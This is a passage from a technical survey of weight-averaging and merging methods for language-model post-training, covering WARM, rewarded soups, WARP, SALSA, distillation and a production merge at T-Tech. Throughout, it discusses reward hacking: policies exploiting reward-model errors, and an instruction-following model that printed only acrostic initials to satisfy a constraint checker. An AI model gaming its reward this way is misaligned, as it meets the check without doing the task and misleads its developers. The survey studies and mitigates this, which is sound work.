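| Unlimited | 0.30 | 2.84 | 0.85 |

A perfect judge would pick an answer with a quality of 3.24. Most of the benefit comes from the first few models, and adding more cannot remove the overstatement of 0.85. The calculation is optimistic in assuming normal errors of constant size, which means true quality never falls as the search gets wider. Real reward models make larger mistakes on answers unlike their training data.

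Reward models trained on the same preferences share errors from several sources. If the labellers favoured long answers, every model can learn to favour them too. If the dataset contains few medical questions, every model is weak on medicine. The models also inherit the same blind spots from pretraining. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this by averaging reward models' scores, using human preference data. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds were more robust than ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, but in both kinds some reward hacks worked on every member.

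Weight averaging has to use reward models from the same pretraining run, which are less effective in combination, because models from separate runs don't start from the same weights. It also produces only one score, so a developer can't use disagreement between the models as a warning. Losing that warning may matter little. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an earlier study in which disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their actual error, partly because the models all came from one language model.

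### WARM

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, applied weight averaging to reward models in three steps:

1. Start M reward models from an SFT model and give each a new output layer, which turns the model's features into a score. Train this layer alone beforehand, so that random weights don't disrupt the features.
2. Train every model on the same preference pairs, but vary the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate. The starting points can also be different checkpoints from one SFT run.
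3. Average the M sets of weights equally and use the result as the reward model.

Sharing a pre-trained output layer avoids the random differences that may have separated the BERT models described earlier. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run worked less well, apparently because late checkpoints were too similar and early ones too inaccurate.

The WARM experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, chose the better summary in each training pair, and much smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. On 92,000 new pairs, averaging two reward models raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The effect on the policies was much larger, because reinforcement learning pushes policies towards answers that the reward model overrates.

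To detect hacking, the researchers scored the policies with a larger control reward model, pretrained separately. The control reward rose and then collapsed, as expected from the KL curve. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse and raised the control reward at a given KL. The policy trained with an average of six models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single model. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. The researchers ran an ordinary ensemble with only two models because of the compute it requires. WARM beat the ensemble at that size, but they did not compare the two methods with six models.

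Averaging weights and averaging scores give the same result to a first approximation, so any advantage of averaging weights must come from smaller effects. Ramé and colleagues explain this advantage with a two-layer model, in which a feature affects the score only if the first layer extracts it and the second layer uses it. If only one of two runs has learned the feature, averaging the scores keeps half of its effect, while averaging the weights halves its contribution in both layers and so keeps only a quarter. With many runs, a feature that each run learns with probability p keeps a share p of its effect when scores are averaged and p² when weights are averaged. For p = 0.2, these shares are 20% and 4%.

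The argument also applies to useful features that only a few runs learn. A feature that every run learns has p = 1, so either method retains it in full.

The team checked the prediction by swapping 25% of the training labels. The weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did, and was slightly more accurate on new kinds of summaries. The wrong labels were the same in every run, but the runs memorised them in different ways, so averaging could weaken what each had memorised. Random swaps are the most favourable case, though, because they follow no simple rule that a model could learn. If a quarter of the labels were wrong because the labellers preferred longer summaries, every run could learn that preference. The paper itself gives reliance on summary length as an example of a bias that WARM would probably keep.

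The main experiment could not have detected such a bias, because PaLM-L both supplied the training labels and judged the final comparisons, including the 79.4% result. If PaLM-L favours some irrelevant feature, the reward models can learn to favour it too, the policies can learn to produce it, and PaLM-L will then rate their summaries more highly. The result is good evidence that averaging helps a policy match PaLM-L's preferences, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the summaries.

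The same reasoning might apply to a soup of DPO models, because DPO treats β log(π_θ/π_ref) as the reward. Averaging several of these rewards corresponds to averaging the policies' log-probabilities. When the models are close together, averaging their weights does approximately the same thing. Ramé and colleagues suggest this extension but don't test it.

Researchers are still looking for ways to combine reward models that take little compute. *UMM-RM* (2025), for example, proposes merging the experts of a mixture-of-experts reward model, and warns that methods based on a single reward model can inherit systematic biases.

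### Rewarded soups

A developer often has several rewards, such as completeness and factual accuracy, and must decide how much weight to give each. The usual approach is to train on a weighted sum of the rewards, which requires a new run for every set of weights. In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead train one policy per reward from a common starting point and interpolate between the policies' parameters. Choosing a different balance then takes only a new average and some evaluation.

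The language experiments in Rewarded Soups used PPO to train LLaMA-7B with pairs of reward models. For news summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. On a plot of one reward against the other, the interpolated models scored above the straight line between the two models trained on a single reward each. The researchers also compared the full interpolation curve with one from many training runs on weighted sums of the rewards. They measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. Interpolation did slightly worse on news (0.367 against 0.340) and about the same on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186), but needed only two training runs in each case.

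A small example shows when this works. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and the rewards are

R_1 = −9(x − 1)² − y²

R_2 = −x² − 9(y − 1)².

The best weights are (1, 0) for R_1 and (0, 1) for R_2. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), scores −2.5 on both rewards, well above the specialists' mean score of −5 on each. Training on the sum of the rewards would do better still, reaching (0.9, 0.9), which scores −0.9 on both. The average scores lower because each reward depends mainly on a different weight, and averaging halves both of the important changes. If the two rewards were equally sensitive to both weights, the average would be the best solution for the sum.

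In one of the paper's experiments, the team trained three policies to locate small, medium and large objects in images, but the equal average of the three only matched the starting model's performance. Training on the combined rewards did no better, so the problem was probably a conflict between the rewards rather than the merge.

Rewarded soups can weaken a hack that exploits only one reward model, because the other policies weren't rewarded for it, but they may not weaken a hack that all the reward models reward. Most of the language results also measure success by the training rewards and don't plot KL divergence, so they show how well a merge trades off the given rewards but not whether readers would like the answers. The image-captioning tests go a little further, since interpolated models often beat both specialists on metrics that neither had trained on, though these were closely related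 measures of word overlap.

### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, merge policies that train against the same reward model. Each round has three stages:

1. Run reinforcement learning M times with different prompt orders. In each run, the reference model for the KL penalty is an exponential moving average of the policy. With the usual setting, it covers roughly the last 100 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it goes.
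2. Merge the policies by applying SLERP to their updates, one layer at a time.
3. Move the merged model back towards the round's starting point by keeping a fraction η of its update, usually 0.3.

The result is the starting point for the next round. After the last round, the developer chooses how far to go from the original SFT model towards the merged policy.

For small updates, reward changes in proportion to the update and KL in proportion to its square. If two runs each gain a reward G at a KL of D, and their updates are perpendicular in their effect on the outputs, the plain average keeps the gain G but halves the KL. SLERP restores the length of the update, which gives a gain of 1.41G at a KL of D. Moving back towards the start by keeping 0.3 of that update leaves a gain of 0.42G at a KL of 0.09D. This is consistent with what Ramé and colleagues observed: averaging mainly lowered KL,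 SLERP mainly raised reward, and moving back towards the start cut KL by more than it cut reward.

Under the same approximation, shrinking any update traces a curve above the straight line between the starting model and the final one, even if the merge contributed nothing. WARP's curve should therefore be compared with those of the individual training runs, and it was above those as well. The experiments used Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. Merging more policies, up to five, improved the curve, and so did each of five rounds.

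But the reward on those plots came from the model that the policies trained against. The researchers used the largest reward model available, so they had no stronger one to act as a control. Separate preference comparisons gave a less favourable picture of the later rounds. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where zero means no overall preference, the average scores against Mixtral, a larger open model, were:

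| Model | Score against Mixtral |
|---|---|
| One run with a moving-average reference | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 |

The reward at a given KL kept improving after the third round, but the preference scores did not. The differences between the last three rounds may be noise, but the same pattern would be expected if the later gains came partly from errors in the reward model. WARP's first round took two runs of 9,000 steps, and three rounds took 46,000 steps in total, so part of its advantage over a single run may come from the extra computation.

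The third-round model scored 66.8% on GSM8K, compared with 55.6% for Google's Gemma 1.1 release, and scored higher on five other benchmarks. This is reassuring, since a policy that had mostly learned to exploit its reward model would be unlikely to improve at arithmetic. But Gemma 1.1 was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

The case for WARP reducing reward hacking is weaker than the case for WARM. When reward models disagree, averaging them can cancel their mistakes. WARP's policies all learn from one reward model, so they are all exposed to the same mistakes. Even if two policies find different hacks, averaging may not remove either. In the small-update approximation, the merged policy has half of each hack and the same total reward from hacking. Averaging can still remove drift that earned no reward, such as a loss of general knowledge that differed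 between runs.

### SALSA

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, changed only the reference model. They trained two SFT models with different seeds and started PPO from one of them, but used the average of the two as the reference for the KL penalty. Before reinforcement learning, the averaged model scored higher on the reward model than either SFT model, so the penalty pulls the policy towards a higher-scoring model.

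SALSA was compared with ordinary PPO on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three sets of prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Counting a tie as half a win, SALSA's win rate ranged from 50.7% to 57.2%. Ties were common. With Llama 2 on the MT-Bench questions, SALSA had 29 wins, 21 losses and 110 ties, which is well within the range of chance. Five of the nine results are more than two standard deviations from an even split, including all three on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical questions. A small improvement is therefore likely, but ordinary PPO was a weak baseline, as it barely beat the SFT model on most of the tests.

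Chegini and colleagues used the best penalty coefficient for each method, 0.2 for PPO and 0.01 for SALSA. PPO produced gibberish at 0.01, so the averaged reference seems to make a much weaker penalty safe. SALSA's higher reward scores, which the paper presents as evidence of better exploration, therefore come from policies that were freer to move away from their reference. Without a comparison at equal KL, the win rates are better evidence than the reward scores. Starting PPO from the averaged model would test whether the benefit comes from the reference or simply from having a better SFT model.

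The researchers also tried keeping both SFT models as references and averaging the two KL penalties. This did no better than PPO (48.4% and 47.2% on two benchmarks), and they conclude that averaging the weights is essential. The result is surprising, because

½ KL(π, π_1) + ½ KL(π, π_2) = KL(π, π_g) + a constant,

where π_g is proportional to √(π_1 π_2). Two penalties are thus equivalent to one penalty towards an ensemble of the SFT models, which a weight average should resemble if the models are close together. Either these two models were too far apart for that, or the difference is noise. Neither of the two results is significantly below 50%.

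With a large penalty coefficient, SALSA's policies collapsed to empty answers. An empty answer has no tokens that can differ from the reference, so its KL is zero. In SALSA, the policy and the reference differ from the first step, so shortening the answers reduces the penalty immediately. In ordinary PPO, the two start out identical, so every answer initially has zero KL and shortening it does not reduce the penalty.

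### Experts that drift apart

Rewarded soups merges the specialists only once, after they have finished training. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) argues that specialists with conflicting rewards can diverge so far by then that the merged model performs poorly on every reward. Its method, IterativeRS, merges the specialists every m steps and restarts each one from the merged model. With m = 1 it is equivalent to training on the combined reward, and with m equal to the length of the run it is rewarded soups.

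They compared the three approaches on tasks with three rewards each. The summarisation test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the others used versions of GPT-2 that generate molecules and DNA sequences. The table shows average scores, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Combined reward | Rewarded soups | IterativeRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
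| DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summaries | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

The first two columns amount to an independent check of rewarded soups, which did at least as well as the combined reward on every task. IterativeRS improved on it by 7%, 5% and 2%, but its scores on molecules were less balanced across the three rewards than either alternative's.

These results are consistent with the claim about divergence but don't test it directly, because Ghari and colleagues don't report how far apart the specialists were when they merged. For theoretical support, they derive a bound on the final loss that includes a term growing roughly with the square of m. The proof assumes a convex loss, which doesn't hold for language models, and they caution that a tighter bound doesn't necessarily mean better performance in practice. In the summarisation test, IterativeRS also had more chances to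 select a good merge. Both methods tried seven sets of coefficients at each merge, but rewarded soups merged once, while IterativeRS merged every 40 steps of a 160-step run.

Researchers could test this directly by saving the specialists at several points in training, measuring the distance between them at each point, and merging those saved at the same point. If divergence is the cause, the merged models should lose more of the specialists' gains as the distance grows, even while the specialists are still improving.

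## Merging compared with joint training and distillation

Joint training and distillation are alternatives to merging for a developer who wants one model to handle several domains. Joint training puts the data from every domain into a single run, and distillation uses specialists as teachers for a student model. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three methods by what they reuse: the specialists' updates for merging, their datasets for joint training, and both the specialists and the data for distillation.

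The three methods also leave different records. A merge leaves the specialists' checkpoints and a formula that turns them into the final weights. Joint training leaves one run in which almost every step mixes several domains, so no checkpoint shows what a single domain contributed. Distillation leaves the specialists' checkpoints and a further training run, but no formula that connects the specialists' weights to the student's.

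### How multi-teacher distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, a teacher writes answers and the student learns to imitate them. The student therefore practises only on text that the teacher wrote, and gets no guidance on how to continue after a mistake of its own. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student write the answers. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) presents a version with several teachers. After SFT, the developers train a specialist for each domain, mostly with reinforcement learning, and then repeat four steps:

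1. The student answers a prompt from one of the domains.
2. The specialist for that domain reads the answer and computes the probability that it would have given each token, given the tokens before it. The specialist writes nothing itself.
3. Each token gets a score, the log of the specialist's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. Training raises the student's probability for tokens with positive scores and lowers it for tokens with negative ones.

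In symbols, the score of token y_t is

A_t = log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t),

where π_T is the specialist, π_θ is the student, x is the prompt and y_<t is the answer so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.1, the score is −1.61. If the student gave it 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the score is +1.10. Averaged over the student's own choices, the score is minus the KL divergence from the student to the specialist, so training brings the two closer together.

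This distillation method trains the student quickly because it identifies which tokens in an answer to change, whereas GRPO usually gives every token the same advantage. In experiments by Wu, Yang and colleagues, the student made at least 70% of its total gain in the first 100 of 300 steps.

But a token on which the student and specialist agree scores zero even if the answer is wrong, so the basic method doesn't train the student to improve on its teachers. Xiaomi therefore adds α times an ordinary reinforcement-learning advantage, such as GRPO's, to each token's score. According to the survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the later MiMo-V2.5 does the same. It can also use a frozen copy of the student as a teacher, to stop the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs.

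Developers can also compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, rather than only for the token the student chose. This full-vocabulary version gives a less noisy signal but takes more memory. A top-K version compares only the K most likely tokens.

Distillation, like merging, works better when the models share a common origin. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, found that the single-token and top-K versions worked about equally well when the teachers came from the student's own line of training. They then replaced the mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model from outside that line. With the single-token version, two of the five benchmark scores fell, one from 51 to 46 and the other from 65 to 52. With top-K, training collapsed at around step 18, and the same two scores ended below 1.

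### Two controlled comparisons

*To Mix or To Merge*, by researchers at Samsung and Peking University, compares all three approaches on a four-billion-parameter model. They ran SFT on Qwen3-4B-Base with 14 million examples, then used GRPO to train five specialists in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agentic tool use, for 400 steps each. The joint run mixed the specialists' training data and lasted 1,000 steps. Distillation used the five specialists as teachers and the SFT model as the student.

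Wu, Yang and colleagues used the same five domains but started from two models that had already had extensive post-training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning switched off. They trained the specialists for 300 steps and the joint model for 800.

The table shows mean scores over nine benchmarks in the Samsung study and eight in the other. The specialists' row takes each benchmark from the specialist for that domain, so it describes five models rather than one. (For the Samsung study, the first two rows are averages of the printed scores.)

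| | *To Mix or To Merge*, 4B | Wu, Yang and colleagues, 4B | Wu, Yang and colleagues, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.96 | 57.0 | 42.0 |
| Specialists | 60.18 | 63.9 | 53.8 |
| Plain mean | 53.74 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| TIES | 61.00 | 61.7 | 49.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.22 | 63.7 | 53.7 |
| Joint training | 61.18 | 62.3 | 54.6 |
| Distillation | 60.46 | 63.3 | 53.2 |

In every column, a good merge, joint training and distillation are within two points of each other and of the specialists. The plain mean kept only 47% of the specialists' gain in the Samsung study, and 25% and 16% in the other study.

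The shrinkage formula predicts that averaging five perpendicular updates preserves a fifth of each, so the Samsung figure is the surprising one, and the starting model probably explains it. In the Samsung study, training on instruction following alone raised the AIME 2024 mathematics score from 56.0 to 67.8, so the runs seem to have learned something in common, which averaging preserves. In the other study, the instruction-following and agentic specialists changed reasoning scores by at most about two points.

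Results for TIES also differ between the two studies. It matched task arithmetic in one and did much worse in the other, especially at 8 billion parameters. The length of the update is again a likely reason. Wu, Yang and colleagues ran task arithmetic with λ = 0.6, which makes the update three times as long as the plain mean. Their version of SCE, which kept every position and normalised the result, also did badly, scoring 59.9 and 46.1.

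In the 8B model, lengthening the update by raising λ from 0.3 to 1 also increased the average answer from 2,042 to 7,334 tokens. The share of answers containing a reasoning trace, which the chosen mode should suppress, rose from about zero to 66%. The researchers chose a λ of 0.6 to limit these effects, although higher values scored better. Even at 0.6, the merged model gave longer answers than the specialists, so its lead over the mathematics specialist on AIME 2026 (43.3 against 39.9) may partly come from more reasoning per answer.

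### What each approach costs

In the Samsung study, training the five specialists took 15,779 GPU hours and the joint run took 10,051, or 63.7% as many. Wu, Yang and colleagues found similar ratios, 58% for the 4B model and 67% for the 8B model. Joint training therefore uses the least compute for a developer who has no specialists yet, but merging existing specialists takes only minutes.

Distillation itself also takes fairly little compute. In the second study it took 741 GPU hours for the 4B model and 899 for the 8B model, against 5,220 and 4,670 for training the specialists. With specialist training included, it used the most compute of any approach, 1.14 and 1.19 times as much as the specialists alone. *To Mix or To Merge* lists 968 GPU hours for 200 steps of distillation, but its appendix describes 300 steps, which would take about 1,450 hours at the same rate. It's unclear which run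 length produced the score of 60.46, so its half-point gap from TIES shouldn't be given much weight.

The Samsung team also tried to equalise the budgets by merging specialists after 200 steps each, for a total of 1,000. The merged model averaged 57.03, and joint training averaged 61.18. This equalised the number of steps but not the computation. If every step of a specialist's run took the same time, the shortened runs used about 7,900 GPU hours, a fifth less than the joint run. The result still favours joint training, but by less than the gap in scores if computation is taken into account.

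GPU hours don't measure elapsed time. The longest specialist run in the Samsung study took 6,404 GPU hours. A company with enough hardware to train all five specialists at once could therefore finish sooner than with a joint run that used as many GPUs as one specialist run. It could also retrain one weak specialist without retraining the other four.

### Where the averages hide differences

Instruction following shows the largest cost of combining domains. On IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, the specialists of Wu, Yang and colleagues scored 49.0 at 4B and 42.8 at 8B:

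| IFBench score | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.3 | 25.9 |
| Specialist | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Joint training | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Distillation | 47.3 | 42.8 |

Distillation kept nearly all of the gain on instruction following, and the merge kept about 60%. The order reverses on mathematics. At 8B, joint training scored 45.7 on AIME 2025, the specialist 39.2 and distillation 37.1. Mathematics benefits from training on science and code, but instruction following does not, so joint training and merging gain on mathematics and lose on instruction following. Distillation follows each teacher on its own domain, so it avoids the loss but misses the gain.

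Wu, Yang and colleagues attribute joint training's IFBench shortfall to the small share of instruction-following data in the mixture (19%). Their joint run saw about 19,500 such prompts, half as many as the specialist. The joint run in the Samsung study also saw about half as many as its specialist but scored slightly higher on IFBench (61.2 against 59.5), so the number of prompts can't be the whole explanation. The Samsung runs were longer and used twice the learning rate, so both Samsung models may have been closer to the best score this data allows.

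*To Mix or To Merge* proposes that a merge benefits from "policy neighbours", which are specialists whose behaviour on a domain is close to the merged model's, as measured by KL divergence. Adding the agentic specialist to the coding specialist, for instance, raised the LiveCodeBench v5 score from 65.0 to 66.5, while adding the mathematics specialist lowered it to 60.4. The definition has limited practical use because a developer has to make the merged model before measuring which specialists are its neighbours.

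### Do the updates overlap or stay perpendicular?

The Samsung team also compared which weights the specialists changed. They counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.1% of its value, and about 30% of the weights in each run did. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that either had changed. In a middle layer this overlap was 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 0.18 for random sets of the same size. At an overlap of 0.47, a weight changed in one run had about a 64% chance of being changed in the other, compared with 30% for random sets.

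The number format may explain part of this. Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, so a tiny update is more likely to change the stored weight if that weight is small. All five runs started from the same checkpoint, so they had the same small weights.

Two updates can change the same weights and still be perpendicular, so overlap is consistent with the finding of Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, that GRPO updates for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. For example, the updates (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both change all four weights, but their cosine similarity is zero.

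The two claims could conflict over the direction of the updates, since *To Mix or To Merge* reports positive cosines between the domains, which it describes as modest. They are highest among mathematics, coding and science. The team measured the cosines only over the weights that both runs had changed, after a random projection to 256 dimensions. The projection preserves a cosine on average but adds an error of about 1/√256, or 0.06, to each measurement. Averaging over several weight matrices reduces the error, but the method is still poor at distinguishing a very small cosine from zero.

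Wu, Yang and colleagues measured the cosines directly in one middle layer. The cosine between mathematics and science was 0.022 in the 4B model and 0.051 in the 8B model. It was about 0.01 between mathematics and code, and at most 0.0023 in absolute value for every pair that included instruction following or tool use. Random directions in a layer of 100 million weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so the reasoning domains have something in common. Zhu and colleagues' value of 0.00001 is about what chance would give across a whole model, so there is some disagreement about whether any alignment exists.

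The disagreement hardly matters for merging, because the updates are close enough to perpendicular at all of these values for the shrinkage argument to hold. Averaging five updates preserves 20% of each if they are exactly perpendicular, and 21.6% if every pair has a cosine of 0.02.

Training on two domains can still affect behaviour in similar ways when the cosine between their weight changes is small. In the 8B model, the mathematics and science runs had a cosine of 0.051, but they raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 46.0 to 52.4 and 52.5 respectively. A cosine counts every weight change by its size, while a model's answers may depend much more on some changes than on others.

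### Which problems the combined models solve

Models with equal scores can solve different problems, so the Samsung team compared gains on individual test problems. They measured how much each model's accuracy on a problem rose above the SFT model's, counting any fall as zero. They then used cosine similarity to compare each combined model's gains with the largest gain any specialist made on each problem. On most domains, the TIES merge matched the specialists more closely than joint training or distillation did. *To Mix or To Merge* concludes that merging mainly passes on what the specialists learned, while further training also develops other abilities.

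Mathematics had the most consistent gains, which the team takes as a sign that mathematical skill resists interference. Measurement noise could also explain this. The team averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem but made only one at each question in GPQA-Diamond and in BFCL, the tool-use benchmark. Chance successes on single attempts differ between models and lower their measured similarity.

Joint training had uneven effects across the problems in AIME 2025. By the paper's printed scores, the jointly trained model beat the mathematics specialist on 12 of 30 problems, did worse on 9 and tied on 9, although the paper's text gives these counts as 16, 11 and 3. Accuracy rose by 21 to 50 percentage points on the four problems with the largest gains and fell by more than 20 points on two others.

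The team also asked each model to judge its own work on four benchmarks. In one test the model saw only its final answer, and in the other only its reasoning.

| | Judging final answers | Judging reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| TIES merge | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| Joint training | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| Distillation | 78.9 | 81.0 |

The jointly trained model was much worse at judging reasoning. On IFEval, 93.5% of its answers satisfied the instructions, but it scored only 27.5 as a judge of its reasoning. The paper suggests that competing signals from different domains damaged this ability.

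Some of the fall may come from the scoring rule, which treats a missing verdict as a rejection, so a model that often failed to print its verdict in the required form would look like a very harsh judge. Each model also judged its own answers, so the models were tested on different material. The joint run was two and a half times as long as each specialist's, so the fall could also come from long training rather than from mixing domains. Testing the jointly trained model at 400 steps would help separate these causes. For now, the result is a good reason to test for this weakness, but it doesn't establish that joint training causes it.

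Wu, Yang and colleagues tested whether combining domains lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They gave the 4B models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The combined models were 4.5 to 6.9 points ahead of the starting model with one attempt, but indistinguishable from it with 32. All three approaches seem to make existing solutions more likely rather than add new ones, though AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the test could have missed a small increase in what the models can solve. None of the approaches lowered scores on factual recall or reasoning over long documents, which the training left out.

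### Distillation in released models

Several developers adopted multi-teacher distillation in 2026. Xiaomi used it for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The student outscored its best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On AIME 2025, its score rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, compared with 93.9% for the best teacher. These results are compatible with the ceiling that Wu, Yang and colleagues found, because Xiaomi added outcome rewards to the distillation.

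The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* overstates its results in claiming that its distillation method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain. On BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, distillation raised the student's score from 42.5 to 45.4, which closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher's 51.7. On a creative-writing test, the student's score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. These results also don't support the report's claim that merging loses more performance than distillation, because they don't include a merge of the teachers.

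DeepSeek uses a similar process. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each domain, using SFT and then GRPO, before training one unified model by on-policy distillation. The survey *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the full vocabulary.

NVIDIA combined joint training with distillation in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model. The company first ran reinforcement learning on a mixture of all its domains, including terminal use, search, safety and chat. It found that as the number of domains grew, each domain had too few examples in a batch, which weakened the training signal for that domain. It therefore trained more than ten specialists and distilled them into the jointly trained model. The two controlled comparisons used only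 five domains, so they don't show whether joint training would still do as well with the number NVIDIA needed.

Other developers give organisational reasons for merging. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts, one for agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation, that the developers could train and evaluate separately before combining them. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) adds that training on one domain after another could make the result depend on the order of the domains.

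Distillation also scales to many teachers, because each answer needs only one teacher. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialist models with 250 billion parameters each. The developers kept all twelve sets of weights in CPU memory and moved one set at a time onto the GPUs.

### The specialists' place in the lineage

A developer with a merge's ingredients can remove one specialist's term, λ_i τ_i, and recompute the weights. In distillation, the specialists influence the student's training steps through the scores they give to tokens. The changes from all those steps accumulate in the student's weights, which have no separate term for each specialist. To remove one specialist's influence, the developer has to repeat the distillation without it.

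Rebuilding a distilled model therefore takes more than the specialists' weights and a list of coefficients. The developer also needs the student's starting checkpoint, the prompts and their order, the rule that assigned each prompt to a teacher, each teacher's share of the mixture, and the settings and random choices used to generate the student's answers. In part of the distillation for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the alignment specialist had a share of 30%, three specialists for images and video had 20% each, and a copy of the student itself had 10%. Unlike merge coefficients, these percentages describe how training used the teachers and don't measure how much of the final weights came from each.

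Saving the specialists' scores during distillation lets the developer see which specialist made each token more or less likely, in which answer and at which step. Merging leaves no such record because it combines whole updates at once.

A distilled model can also descend from averaged weights. NVIDIA chose the pretrained checkpoint for Nemotron 3 Ultra from a large set of merges, and the chosen merge covered 500 billion tokens of training. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small text-recognition model that began as a merge and was then distilled from several larger teachers. As with LongCat-Flash-Thinking, the merge formula alone would not be enough to reproduce either model's released weights.

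Nemotron 3 Ultra's lineage is harder to follow because, after each distillation, NVIDIA trained new specialists from the updated student and distilled them into the next student. A second-round mathematics specialist starts from a model that has already learned from the first-round specialists in every domain. A fault in a first-round safety specialist could therefore reach the released model through the mathematics specialist, even if that specialist's own training data contained nothing about safety.

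## Setting the coefficients and testing the result

Computing a merge takes minutes, so most of the remaining work is choosing the coefficients and testing the resulting models. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of both. It describes how T-Tech, which hosts its own language models for more than 200 internal applications, built a 32-billion-parameter model that now handles half of its platform's traffic, about 116 million requests a month.

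### A merge of three GRPO runs

The developers started from Qwen3-32B, adapted its tokenizer to Russian, and ran SFT on a mixture of data from every domain. They then started three GRPO runs from that checkpoint. The general run (150 steps) used a reward model. The instruction-following run (100 steps) used programs to check whether answers met the stated constraints. The function-calling run (200 steps) rewarded tool calls that exactly matched a reference. Together the runs took 130 hours on 32 GPUs.

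Each reward could be exploited in a different way. When asked to answer a statistics question as an acrostic, the instruction-following model printed only the required initial letters. The function-calling model tended to call a tool whenever it was in doubt, and the general run needed a penalty on long answers. Because the runs were separate, T-Tech could fix each problem without affecting the other two runs. It also tried DPO on the instruction-following data, but this made answers about 1.5 times as long without improving instruction following.

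The merge has two stages:

θ_1 = slerp(θ_IF, θ_FC; t_1)

θ_merged = slerp(θ_1, θ_general; t_2)

IF stands for instruction following and FC for function calling. In the first stage, t_1 differs between groups of weights. For the attention layers, which move information between tokens, t_1 is 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 1. For the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it is one minus the attention value, so 0.3 for attention goes with 0.7 for feed-forward. For all other weights, it is 0.5. In the second stage, t_2 is 0.8 for all weights.

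T-Tech chose these coefficients by grid search on validation data. Choosing freely among five values for each of the model's 64 blocks would allow about 5 × 10⁴⁴ combinations, so the search can have covered only a few patterns. The paper does not report the chosen pattern or the number of merges tried. It also does not specify which side t_2 favours. By the formula above, the general run has a coefficient of 0.8 and the other two share 0.2, but if the developers listed the models in the opposite order, the general run has only 0.2.

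The table compares the merge with the alternatives. The first two columns are chat benchmarks that a language model judges, ruIFEval tests instruction following in Russian, and BFCL tests function calling. (The ruIFEval scores are converted to percentages.)

| | Arena-Hard, Russian | In-house Arena | ruIFEval | BFCL, English | BFCL, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 92.45 | 66.00 | 78.7 | 68.59 | 58.18 |
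| Specialist for the domain | 95.26 | 70.73 | 82.7 | 72.25 | 66.73 |
| Two-stage SLERP | 93.87 | 69.57 | 79.9 | 72.27 | 65.96 |
| One-stage SLERP | 92.15 | 64.42 | 78.1 | 70.84 | 64.41 |
| TIES | 90.74 | 63.76 | 76.5 | 69.18 | 63.14 |
| Joint GRPO from the SFT model | 94.04 | 70.27 | 77.0 | 70.38 | 60.88 |
| Joint GRPO from the general run | 94.65 | 70.45 | 78.6 | 72.06 | 65.29 |
| Two-stage SLERP, then SFT | 94.12 | 68.10 | 79.5 | 71.83 | 65.40 |

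The deployed merge kept all of the English function-calling gain, 91% of the Russian one and 75% of the gain on the in-house Arena, but only 30% of the gain in instruction following. Merging and joint training were also weakest at instruction following in the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues described earlier. Interference may explain part of the loss, since the general run alone lowered the ruIFEval score from 78.7 to 77.3.

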